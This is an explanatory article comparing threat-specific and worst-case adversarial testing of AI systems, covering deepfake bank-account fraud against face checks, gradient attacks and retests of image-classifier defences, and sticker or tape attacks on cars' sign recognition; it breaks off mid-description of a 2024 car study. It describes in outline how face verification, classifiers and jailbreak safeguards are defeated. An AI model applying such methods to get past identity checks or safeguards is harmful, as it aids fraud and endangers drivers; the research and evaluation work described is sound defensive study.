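# Testing deployed AI systems against specific attackers or against the general worst case

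## What the two kinds of test measure, and what it means to predict a failure

Adversarial testing means attacking an AI system to learn how it fails when somebody wants it to fail. Developers, academics and regulators do it to image classifiers, spam filters, face checks, chatbots and AI agents. Ordinary testing measures errors on typical inputs. Attackers send atypical ones, so a system that is almost always right in normal use can still fail against someone who has worked out what it gets wrong.

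In a *threat-specific evaluation*, testers describe a concrete attacker with a stated goal and limited resources, then find out whether that attacker would succeed. In a *general worst-case evaluation*, they set an abstract limit on what an attack may do, without specifying an attacker, and score the system against the strongest attack they can find within that limit. The two evaluations can give conflicting results for the same product, so a company that can afford only one would want to know which better predicts what happens after deployment.

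### An attacker in four parts

A *threat model* is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as part of the defence itself, since without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. (An attacker with no limits at all could simply rewrite the model.)

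For example, a fraudster might want to get past a bank's face check. At the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, an applicant submits a photo of an identity document and then a selfie, and software compares the two, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026).

The fraudster's goal is to pass as somebody else. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) lists opening accounts, taking out loans and making transactions as the next steps. The only error that helps the fraudster is being accepted as that other person. Turning away a genuine customer is a nuisance for the bank but doesn't help the fraudster.

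The fraudster knows roughly what any applicant could learn by applying, namely which pictures the bank wants and whether it accepted them. The fraudster can show the camera something false, and can also replace its feed with prepared video, which security engineers call an injection attack.

The *attack budget* is the queries, computation, money or skilled time an attacker may spend. According to American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security*, everything a criminal needs, including stolen personal data and an AI face generator, costs less than $300. Some attackers use more resources. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that Spanish police arrested a man who allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people to a company that issues digital certificates, and who used 24 devices and more than 320 phone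 lines.

Test laboratories turn such descriptions into procedures. *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*, from the laboratory iBeta, sets out levels of testing defined by the time, skill and equipment an attacker has. At Level 1 the testers get eight hours per test subject or type of fake, need no expertise, and use equipment from a normal home or office. The product passes only if none of their fakes gets through. Level 2 allows two to four days and moderate skill.

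A description like this can be wrong about the attacker's access even when it states the budget correctly. iBeta's levels cover *presentation attacks*, in which the attacker shows the camera a fake. Injected video, which bypasses the camera, is covered by *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login and identity products. Under these rules, the vendor must document its protections against injected video and the laboratory must check the documents. A future draft may add hands-on attempts to break those protections.

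### The attacker inside a worst-case score

The standard worst-case measure comes from image classification. On a test set of $n$ labelled photographs, the definition that Carlini and colleagues give comes to

$$\text{score}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{d(z,\,x_i)\,<\,\epsilon}\;\text{loss}\big(f(z),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the photographs, $y_i$ is its correct label and $f$ is the model. The function $d$ measures the distance between an altered photograph $z$ and the original, and $\epsilon$ is the largest distance allowed. A common choice of $d$ is the largest change to any single pixel. The loss is the size of the model's error. The measure is the loss under the most damaging allowed alteration of each photograph, averaged over all photographs. A related measure averages the size of the smallest alteration that makes the model err.

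For most models of interest, nobody can compute that maximum exactly, so testers run the strongest attacks they have and report the worst result. A published score can overstate a system's robustness, because somebody may later find a stronger attack.

This mentions no criminal or motive, but it still assumes a threat model. The attacker wants either any error or one the tester picked, knows everything about the model, sets pixel values directly and has ample computing power. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) traces the last assumption to an influential paper by Anish Athalye and co-authors, who argued that restricting an adversary's computation artificially "is not meaningful". The only firm restriction is $\epsilon$. Researchers often call it a "perturbation budget", which is unfortunate because $\epsilon$ is a pixel distance, and a sum of money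 such as $300 can't be converted into one.

"Worst case" thus means the worst within a region that somebody chose. If a face matcher truly has no errors inside the limit, it is safe from every weaker attacker whose images also stay inside the limit. The fraudster's images don't, because putting another person's features on a selfie changes a great many pixels by a lot. If the matcher fails the test, a damaging image exists somewhere near a normal one, but an attacker with a few hundred dollars might not find it, or might not bother looking when a cruder fake works.

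### Access, adaptation and success rates

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker can see the model's internals, while in a *black-box* attack they see only its inputs and outputs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the access that ordinary users have. It says white-box attacks are studied mainly to test systems against worst-case adversaries. Many attackers are in between (*grey-box*) and know, for example, the model's design but not its parameters.

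An attacker's access affects how many queries they can make. NIST reports that recent black-box methods can fool a classifier with fewer than about 1,000 queries. A researcher with a copy of the software can run that many with almost no effort, but the fraudster has to submit an application in a stolen name for each query, and the Spanish suspect managed 38 applications.

Testers also have to decide whether to adapt their attack to the defence. A *static attack* is fixed in advance, while an *adaptive attack* is one the attacker designs or adjusts against the particular defence under test. For example, a tester could run a static attack by replaying last year's collection of fake selfies against this year's software, or an adaptive one by studying what the new software rejects and changing the fakes accordingly. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict their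 surroundings, sets the rule that a fixed attack on a fixed defence cannot support a claim of robustness against someone who knows the defence or can keep trying.

This distinction is independent of the one between specific and general tests, though people often confuse the two. A laboratory can model a test on a specific, well-described fraudster and still use outdated fakes. A general test can also be static, as many *jailbreak* benchmarks are. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A *safeguard* is any measure meant to stop misuse, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, or monitoring accounts. A *universal jailbreak* is a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests.

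*Prompt injection* is an attack on a language model that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them against its user's interest. *Capability gain*, or uplift, is what an attack lets the attacker do beyond what other available tools allow. A jailbreak that yields only what a search engine would have found has a capability gain near zero. A *red team* is a group of people or programs that looks for such weaknesses on behalf of a system's owner or a regulator.

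Most tests of either kind produce an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that succeed, or of attacker goals that are reached, within a stated budget. These two shares can be very different. If one attempt in ten succeeds, and attempts are independent, an attacker with ten tries reaches the goal with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. The same system can therefore be accurately described as having a success rate of 10% per attempt or about 65% per goal. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, warns that success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and can't be compared directly across different ones.

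### The case for each

One argument for general tests is that a defence should not depend on attackers' ignorance. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a principle Claude Shannon later shortened to "the enemy knows the system". Designs leak and staff change jobs, so a defence that relies on secrecy could fail at any time. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning, and allow a defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. A password can meet that standard more easily than a face-matching model, which a bank cannot replace overnight. General tests are also meant to cover attackers nobody has described yet. A threat model written around masks and printed photographs does not cover injected video,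 and a product may stay in service for years after its test. A deliberate search also finds rare failures that random testing misses: if a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. Finally, people can compare defences if they are tested under the same limits on the attacker. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that white-box attacks are the strongest and so give the most accurate measurements, though it would add computational effort to the definition of what an attacker can do.

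The argument for specific tests is that real attackers have limits and purposes, and that money spent defending against implausible attacks is not available for likely ones. Eykholt and colleagues examine a published attack on software that flags improper access to hospital records. The attack assumes a nurse or doctor who can see inside the detection model and knows all or part of the access log. Even the partial version requires knowledge of about 24,700 of a week's 82,498 requests, whereas a physician who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140. Anyone with the necessary access would probably work in the IT department and could bypass the detector. The same assumptions shape defences. All 31 defences against such attacks that Eykholt and colleagues examined in an IBM software library either filter inputs or change the model. None of them watches for the burst of odd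 queries that usually comes before an attack, because the imagined attacker has already got past that stage. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) had already criticised most of the field's set-ups as "abstract, toy games".

Neither argument settles which test predicts failures better. Kerckhoffs's principle is advice on how to design a system, and a designer can follow it without believing that the next attacker will know the system's design. The hospital example shows that one imagined attacker was implausible, but it does not show that testers can identify the plausible ones in advance.

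### What counts as a good prediction

Prediction can mean several things, and a test can manage one of them and fail at another. Three questions keep them apart:

1. Did the test rank systems as deployment or later testing did?
2. Did it identify the kind of failure that occurred?
3. Did it get the rate or cost of failure roughly right?

A buyer choosing between two products needs a graded score to rank them, and many threat-specific tests do not produce one. Every product that passes iBeta's Level 1 has let through zero fakes in the test, so the buyer cannot use the certificate to decide which of two certified products is better. Worst-case scores are graded, but a ranking based on them may be wrong for the attackers the products actually face.

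Whoever repairs the system needs to know how it fails as well as how often. A laboratory might correctly estimate that one fake in fifty gets through, but if it tested only masks and the successful fraudsters all used injected video, its results would not help with the repair.

Rate and cost matter for deciding whether to deploy a system at all, but an accurate rate can be irrelevant to that decision. Under the FIDO Alliance's rules, a laboratory can recruit 100 people and compare each with every other, which makes 4,950 pairs. If it finds no false match, it can conclude with 80% confidence that the software accepts a stranger less than 0.033% of the time ($1.61/4950$). That rate applies to strangers who make no effort to look alike. By contrast, iProov (2026), a company that sells face verification, reports that a Hong Kong fraud ring made 44 account applications with 21 stolen identity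 cards and succeeded about 30 times. That is a success rate of about 68%, roughly two thousand times higher. The banks concerned may never have used software certified under FIDO's rules, so the comparison can't be used to judge FIDO's test, but it does show how much higher a rate for deliberate attacks can be than a rate for chance errors.

### Why the evidence is thin

Figures like the Hong Kong one are rare because somebody has to count the successful frauds, and those are the ones the bank mistook for real customers. The ABN AMRO and Spanish cases are on the public record because something went wrong for the attacker. The ABN AMRO scheme came to light when an application paired a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man. By then, prosecutors told the court, the man had opened 46 accounts. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers*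 (2026), a Dutch news item on his sentencing that June, puts the number at 47 and says he had kept it up for months. In the Spanish case, the suspect's face-changing software glitched and showed his real face to the camera.

This skews any rate computed from incident reports. Suppose 50 of 100 attempts succeed, and the bank records all 50 rejections but notices only 5 of the successes. From its records, the bank would calculate a success rate of 9% (5 of 55 known attempts), when the true rate is 50%. Large counts can have the same problem. NIST cites the identity service ID.me, which found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, but that count excludes any attempts ID.me missed.

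Repairs also make it harder to judge whether a test predicted correctly. When a test finds a serious flaw, the owner usually fixes it, so the predicted failure never happens. To an outsider, a correct warning that led to a repair looks the same as a false alarm. The clearest evidence comes from tests whose warnings everyone ignored, and there is no reason to think those tests are typical.

So in many cases the only available check on a test is a later test by other people with more time or better methods. A later test can show that a weakness was there all along, but not that anyone outside a laboratory would have used it. It also tends to agree better with earlier tests that made similar assumptions. If the later testers had white-box access and unlimited computation, their results will probably agree better with a worst-case score than with a threat-specific one, regardless of what real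 attackers do. Agreement with real attacks therefore deserves more weight than agreement with a second laboratory, even where the field data amount to a handful of court cases.

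## Image classifiers scored against small pixel changes

Image classification, in which a program assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, has the longest record of general worst-case evaluation. Researchers have written more than 3,000 papers on the subject and keep a public leaderboard. Nearly all the evidence on whether the scores predict anything comes from later tests rather than from crimes.

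### Robust accuracy

The usual score is *robust accuracy*, the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly under the worst change within a distance $\epsilon$. With the same symbols as in the loss formula above,

$$\text{robust accuracy}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{d(z,\,x_i)\,\le\,\epsilon}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(z)=y_i\big]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the model's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, so a picture counts toward robust accuracy only if the model gets every allowed version of it right. The unaltered picture is one of those versions, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy.

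CIFAR-10, the most heavily used test set, consists of small colour pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks. A computer stores each picture as 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, for the red, green and blue of every pixel. The standard limit, 8/255, lets the attacker raise or lower each number by up to 8. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and a person would still see the same picture, perhaps a little grainy. Even if the attacker uses only whole numbers, each value has 17 options, so one picture has $17^{3072}$, or about $10^{3780}$, possible versions, which is too many to check.

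The limit also excludes some changes that people hardly notice. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel. Where black meets white, the shift changes a pixel's value by 255, about 32 times the limit.

### Searching with the gradient

Testers search for a damaging version by using the model's *gradient*, which tells them, for each of the 3,072 numbers, whether a slight increase would make the model's error larger or smaller. The basic attack nudges every number in the harmful direction, pulls back any number that has strayed more than 8 from the original, and repeats:

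$$z_{t+1}=\text{Proj}\Big(z_t+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_z\,\text{loss}(f(z_t),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and Proj pulls values back within the limit. With steps of 2, a pixel value that moves in the same direction every time reaches the limit after four steps. Testers usually run hundreds or thousands of steps because the best direction changes as the image changes.

A gradient-based attack searches for a damaging image by repeatedly changing the pixels in the direction that locally increases the classifier's error. The search can miss a damaging image that exists, either because it stops at a local maximum or because the gradient is too erratic to guide it. The tester then reports a robust accuracy that is too high.

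### Two rounds of retests

Many published scores were too high for that reason. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) retested nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient. Some passed the picture through a step with no usable gradient, such as a filter that removes noise. Others added randomness, so that the gradient differed between runs, or put the picture through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrank towards zero or grew extremely large.

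The retesters worked around each of these by substituting a smooth approximation for the filter when computing the gradient, averaging over many random draws, and rewriting the long computations in a form with a usable gradient. Six of the seven defences fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy when tested on their own, and the seventh to 55%. The retesters stayed within the limits set in each defence's own paper, so these results directly refute the original claims.

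The two other defences used *adversarial training*. The developer attacks the model while it is still learning, and trains it on the pictures that the attack produces:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(z,x)\le\epsilon}\text{loss}\big(f_\theta(z),y\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The better of the two scored 47% on CIFAR-10. Its score has held up fairly well since, and the public leaderboard now lists it at 44.04%.

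Almost no designers of defences tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, but the practice spread after 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The added testing didn't help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Most were no more robust than a baseline model. The researchers sent their results to the designers, and all but one group replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

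The original adaptive tests often failed because designers reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to the new one. Some designers set the attack to maximise a quantity that didn't track success, so even a perfect search would have returned images that didn't fool the classifier. Many of the failed attacks were also needlessly complicated. The successful attacks were simpler and used only well-known tools, but none would have worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

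Together the two rounds broke 20 of 22 defences, wholly or in part. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences they tested to illustrate different ideas, so the figure isn't a failure rate for defences in general. It is still strong evidence that a designer's own test is a poor guide to what a determined outsider will find, even when both use the same distance limit and the same access. Athalye and colleagues note that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does, which helps explain the result.

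They also list symptoms of a bad test that a reader can check without running any attack. A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, because the white-box attacker can do everything the black-box attacker can. An attack with no limit on how much it changes the image should succeed every time. If random guessing finds images that fool the classifier and a gradient-based search does not, something is wrong with the gradient.

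### AutoAttack and the leaderboard

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tried to get reliable scores without building an attack by hand for every model. Their leaderboard relies on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with almost nothing to tune. Two follow the gradient using different measures of error. Another looks for the smallest change that pushes the picture into a different class. The last is a black-box attack, which tries random changes without using the gradient and keeps the ones that help. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. In a large-scale study that *RobustBench* cites, AutoAttack produced lower scores than the original papers reported for almost every defence.

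In a small demonstration, Croce and colleagues gave a model 50 pictures, and it classified 46 correctly. One gradient attack changed the answer on 19 of those. The other, run on the remaining 27, changed one more. The model still classified 26 of the 50 correctly after both attacks, a robust accuracy of 52%.

To make automated testing workable, the leaderboard accepts a model only if it has a usable gradient, gives the same output each time for the same input, and contains no internal search loop. These rules exclude most of the designs that had fooled earlier testers, but they also exclude defences that break the rules for a good reason.

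In April 2026 the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had an ordinary accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. It classifies 9,368 of the 10,000 test pictures correctly, but AutoAttack finds a change that makes it misclassify 1,997 of those. A model without any defence gets 94.78% right before the attack and 0% after it. On ImageNet, a larger collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, the best robust accuracy is 59.68%, at the tighter limit of 4/255. The CIFAR-10 leader dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it in first place.

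The second-place model shows why the fixed attacks are not quite enough. Its developers took the top-ranked model and added MeanSparse, an operation that damps small variations in the signals inside the network. The modified model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, which would have been a record. An attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced it to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's score. The developers' other CIFAR-10 entry also appeared to raise a model's score, from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adapted attack cut that to 68.94%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses only the AutoAttack figures and so still names the 75.28% model as the most robust.

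Such corrections are uncommon on the leaderboard. Of its 98 defended CIFAR-10 models, only four lose more than one percentage point of accuracy when the best known attack replaces AutoAttack. The largest drop, from 18.50% to 7.40%, belongs to one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. That defence keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the model's output change abruptly and ruins the gradient. For most of the other models, nobody has recorded an adapted attack that does better, and in some cases perhaps nobody has tried very hard. Still, for models that follow the entry rules, the automatic score seems to be a decent forecast of the result of a stronger test with the same limit.

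### Fog, backgrounds and stray lines

Weather, poor cameras and people with other methods do not keep to the limit of 8/255. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The results run almost opposite to the robustness scores:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy in heavy fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% | 74.4% |
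| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 87.03% | 49.25% | 38.8% |
| WideResNet-34-20, adversarial training | 85.34% | 53.42% | 22.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarial training with extra pictures | 89.69% | 59.53% | 31.1% |

The models in the first and last rows use the same network design. A buyer who chose by robust accuracy would take the last one, but in fog it would be right less than half as often as the undefended model.

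Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, though. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training helps when results are averaged over many kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and compression. One adversarially trained model gets 80.12% of damaged pictures right, against 73.46% for the undefended one. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained network does slightly worse than a smaller network with ordinary training, getting 36.09% right against 39.48%. High robust accuracy is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on damaged pictures unless the kind of damage is specified.

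Robustness to small pixel changes carries over no better to changes made by a person. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best defence on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Other researchers had tried hard to break it within its distance limit and failed. When Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and altered only the background, leaving the digit fully legible, the model's accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a line across the picture at a random angle, which requires no skill or knowledge of the model. Half the time, this produced an error within six attempts.

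They suggest a different test, in which a tester collects families of changes that leave a picture's content intact, keeps some families out of training, and tests the model on those. This wouldn't find the worst case, but it would give some idea of how the model performs on a kind of change its developers had not prepared for.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion eight years later. Adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks, but the protection does not transfer from one threat model to another. Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but it typically covers only changes even smaller than those people fail to notice.

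### Attackers with a particular goal

Robust accuracy also treats all errors alike. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2023), in *Group-based Robustness*, imagine an attacker who wants cars to brake suddenly in traffic. This attacker gains nothing if a car reads a 50 km/h sign as 60, but succeeds if the car reads a speed-limit sign as a stop sign, a no-entry sign or a much lower limit. Neither conventional score fits this attacker, because the untargeted score counts every error and the targeted score counts only errors into a single class, usually picked at random.

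Their replacement counts only the errors that the attacker wants. For the road-sign case it amounts to

$$\text{Rob}=\Pr_{x\,\in\,S}\Big[f(z)\notin T_{y}\ \text{ for every } z \text{ with } d(z,x)\le\epsilon\Big]$$

where $S$ is the set of pictures the attacker can start from and $T_y$ is the set of wrong answers that would help when the true answer is $y$. For a 120 km/h sign, $T_y$ contains the three signs that order an immediate stop and the limits of 20, 30, 50 and 60. For a 20 km/h sign it contains only the three stop orders.

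Suppose two models each have a robust accuracy of 60% on speed-limit signs, but one fails by confusing neighbouring speeds and the other by seeing stop signs. An attacker who wants the signs read as stop signs can't fool the first model but can fool the second on 40% of them. Lin and colleagues found that some real models with similar conventional scores also differed greatly on the new score.

In another example from Lin and colleagues, a bank vault opens only when a face-recognition system identifies three different members of staff. The burglars can choose who impersonates whom, but an alarm sounds after a few failures. A score that treats pictures one at a time can't describe this attack, because success depends on several impersonations at once. If the burglars first estimated which of them could best pass for which employee, they would need up to 99% fewer attempts than if they chose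 pairs at random. The bank can use the same information. When Lin and colleagues trained face-recognition models against attackers with this goal, the models' robustness to them rose by a factor of up to 3.52, with about the same accuracy on normal pictures.

The attacker's goal is specific to a threat, but the rest of the test is general. The attacker still sees the whole model and must keep within a distance limit. The vault and the burglars are also invented, so the work shows that general scores can be misleading about a stated goal, but not that anyone has pursued that goal.

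*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) includes computation as well as distance in the attacker's budget. Some attacks need to know how every input number affects every class, while others need only the gradient of one error measure. On CIFAR-10, the first kind needs 30,720 values per step and the second 3,072, a difference that papers on attacks had largely overlooked. The researchers split known attacks into components, recombined these into 576 attacks, 568 of them new, and compared them on seven data sets. Which attack did best depended heavily on the data, on whether the model had had adversarial training, and on how they counted computation. So a fixed set of attacks may be close to the worst case for one kind of system and well short of it for another. Real attackers do have to use computation, but the attackers in this study, too, had full access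 to the model.

### Security problem or scientific problem

Gilmer and colleagues argue that testing image classifiers against small pixel changes has little to do with security. Under the standard rules, the attacker must start from a random picture and may alter it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers face those rules and could not find one. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but can crop the picture or add a large border because viewers will put up with it. Spammers compose their images from scratch. Someone with a stolen phone can show its camera anything. Even in the favourite example, altered road signs, knocking the sign over is easier and works every time.

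In a test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified pictures and waits for the classifier to make a mistake. Defences against small pixel changes make this attack easier when they lower accuracy on unmodified pictures. The top defended CIFAR-10 model has an accuracy of 93.68% on such pictures, so it makes its first mistake after about 16 pictures on average ($1/0.0632$). The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%, which raises the average to about 200 pictures.

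Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, states in it that he disagrees with this part. He thinks the number of errors matters much less for security than whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it at will and reuse it on other models. A gradient attack on an undefended model produces errors on demand, whereas someone who submits ordinary pictures has to take whatever errors turn up. This argument seems right for an attacker who needs a specific picture to fail, but it matters less for one who would be happy with any failure.

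Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues accept that the small-change limit is a poor match for real threats, but they give three reasons for worst-case testing. The first is security, because some systems have attackers that a defence should stop. The second is reliability, because a deliberate search can find rare failures that matter in a self-driving car even if nobody wants to crash it. The third is scientific. Classifiers match or beat people on many collections of pictures, yet changes that people hardly see can leave the classifiers no better than guessing. This suggests that classifiers recognise things in a fundamentally different way from people, and researchers can use robust accuracy to measure the gap.

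Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that their objections do not apply to the scientific reason for studying small changes, and they recommend that researchers present such work as a contribution to machine learning and drop the claim to security. The fog results weaken the reliability argument, because a search confined to small changes does not show how a classifier handles large ones that occur by chance.

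Carlini and colleagues argue that a model that fails the small-change test is almost certainly not robust to realistic attackers, though passing the test doesn't make it robust to them. The MNIST result agrees with the point about passing. The point about failing doesn't necessarily hold for an attacker as limited as the bank fraudster. It also has little value as a forecast, because undefended classifiers score about 0%. Nearly every classifier in service would fail, so an owner can't use a failure to predict which ones somebody will attack.

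### What robustness costs

Papers on robust models rarely state how much the defence reduced ordinary accuracy. Bunzel calculated this for 186 models from the leaderboard. They trail the best ordinary classifier by an average of 12.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 17.9 on ImageNet. Part of this gap is due to older or smaller networks. Against ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the average gaps are 7.6 and 8.5 points. A robust model beat its ordinary counterpart in only two comparisons, each time by 0.4 points or less.

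Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attackers turn up. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that come from an attacker who plays by the small-change rules. If all errors are equally costly, the robust model makes fewer of them when

$$p>\frac{\Delta_{\text{ordinary}}}{\Delta_{\text{ordinary}}+\Delta_{\text{robust}}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the ordinary accuracy it gives up and $\Delta_{\text{robust}}$ is the robust accuracy it gains. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of this kind in which the break-even share was 7.1%. For the current CIFAR-10 leader and the undefended model on the same leaderboard, the figures are 1.10 and 73.71 points, so the robust model is the better choice once about 1.5% of inputs are attacks. Against an ordinary classifier with 99.5% accuracy, and assuming it would also score 0% under attack, the threshold is about 7.3%.

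The leaderboard provides every number in that calculation except $p$, which the system's owner needs a threat model to estimate. If the likely attackers would use some other method, $p$ is zero no matter how many attackers there are, and the robust model has no benefit to offset its lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

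## Altered road signs tried on commercial cars

Altered road signs are one of the few attacks on computer vision that researchers have tried on both laboratory models and commercial products. Many new cars have a camera behind the windscreen that recognises signs so the dashboard can show the speed limit or a stop warning. Some cars can also use the detected limit to set their speed. An attacker without access to the car's software can still put stickers on a sign or put up a poster beside the road.

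### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a pattern that might pass for graffiti, to make a classifier label it as a speed limit sign. They attacked two classifiers they had built, one for 17 common US signs and one for German signs with the US stop sign swapped in. They had white-box access and searched for a single pattern that would work in many photographs taken from different distances and angles.

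They photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away. The US-sign classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen in all 15, and the German-sign classifier did so in 12. They then filmed the sign with a smartphone while driving towards it at up to 20 mph. The stickers worked in 84.8% of the sampled frames for the US-sign classifier and 87.5% for the German-sign classifier.

The researchers expected the attack to work in common driving conditions because its success rates were high in both tests. But they did not test any car's own software, and they cropped every picture by hand before classifying it. When they cropped less carefully, the classifiers still mislabelled the sign at least 90% of the time, but they gave the label the attack was aiming for in only 70% and 60% of cases. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) still uses cropped photographs, taken of signs printed on A4 paper,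 to score a new attack.

### A moving camera and a wider view

Also in July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car approaching a sign sees it from many distances and angles, and a pattern that works from one position may fail from another. They printed signs altered with older attacks. One attack cut the detection rate to 45% of that for unaltered signs at half a metre, but only to 96% at 1.5 metres. They also drove a car with a windscreen camera towards altered signs and saw few errors, such as a stop sign labelled as a sports ball in two frames. A car that takes a majority vote over frames would ignore those errors. The evidence for the effect of distance was fairly weak, though, because their system detected only 28% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres.

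Eykholt and colleagues had designed their stickers to work over a range of distances and angles, so this objection didn't rule out their attack. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues raised another in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. A classifier labels a cropped picture, but a car needs a *detector*, which must first find the sign in a wide view. Detectors draw imprecise boxes around objects, so the sticker pattern lands in a different part of the box each time. Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the original photographs and videos of the stickered signs. Both found the altered stop signs about as well as ordinary ones.

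This was a static test, since the stickers had been made for a different kind of model. By December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry had themselves fooled both detectors, though only with large changes to the sign (*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, 2017). The group that made the original stickers had also adapted its method to YOLO.

### Tape on a Tesla

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. The security company McAfee followed in February 2020 with tests on two 2016 Teslas with cameras from the supplier Mobileye. Its researchers began with stickers designed against their own classifier, and the car read a 35 mph sign as 85. They then reduced the number of stickers and found that a single strip of black tape about two inches long, which lengthened the middle bar of the 3, was enough.

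Beene (2020), in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, described the attack as tricking a Tesla into speeding, but it also required the driver to double-tap a lever, which in an early version of Tesla's cruise control set the car's speed to the detected limit. The car then began to accelerate towards 85, and the tester braked. Limited tests on a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera produced no misreading, and McAfee called the work "highly academic".

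McAfee learned from testing the finished car that a much cruder change to a sign was enough to fool it, although the laboratory classifier had coped with randomly placed stickers. The test also showed that the error could make the car accelerate. McAfee could not have learned either fact from the classifier.

### Four cars on a car-park roof

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent cars from top-selling brands in the US. They list five candidates (a Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but don't say which four they used, to protect the manufacturers.

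They tried *hiding attacks*, in which stickers stop the car from recognising a real sign. The cars' software is secret, so they used *transfer attacks*, designing the stickers against public detectors and then checking whether they also worked on the cars. They used the three published methods that had already transferred between models in physical tests: RP2 (the stop-sign group's method, in a version for detectors), SIB from 2019 and FTE from 2022. None of the original code was public, so they rebuilt all three.

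Each method produced two sets of stickers per sign, one designed against each of two public detectors. One car recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed limits and one recognises both, which makes five pairs of car and sign and 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker set. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph, on a car-park roof in afternoon sun. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

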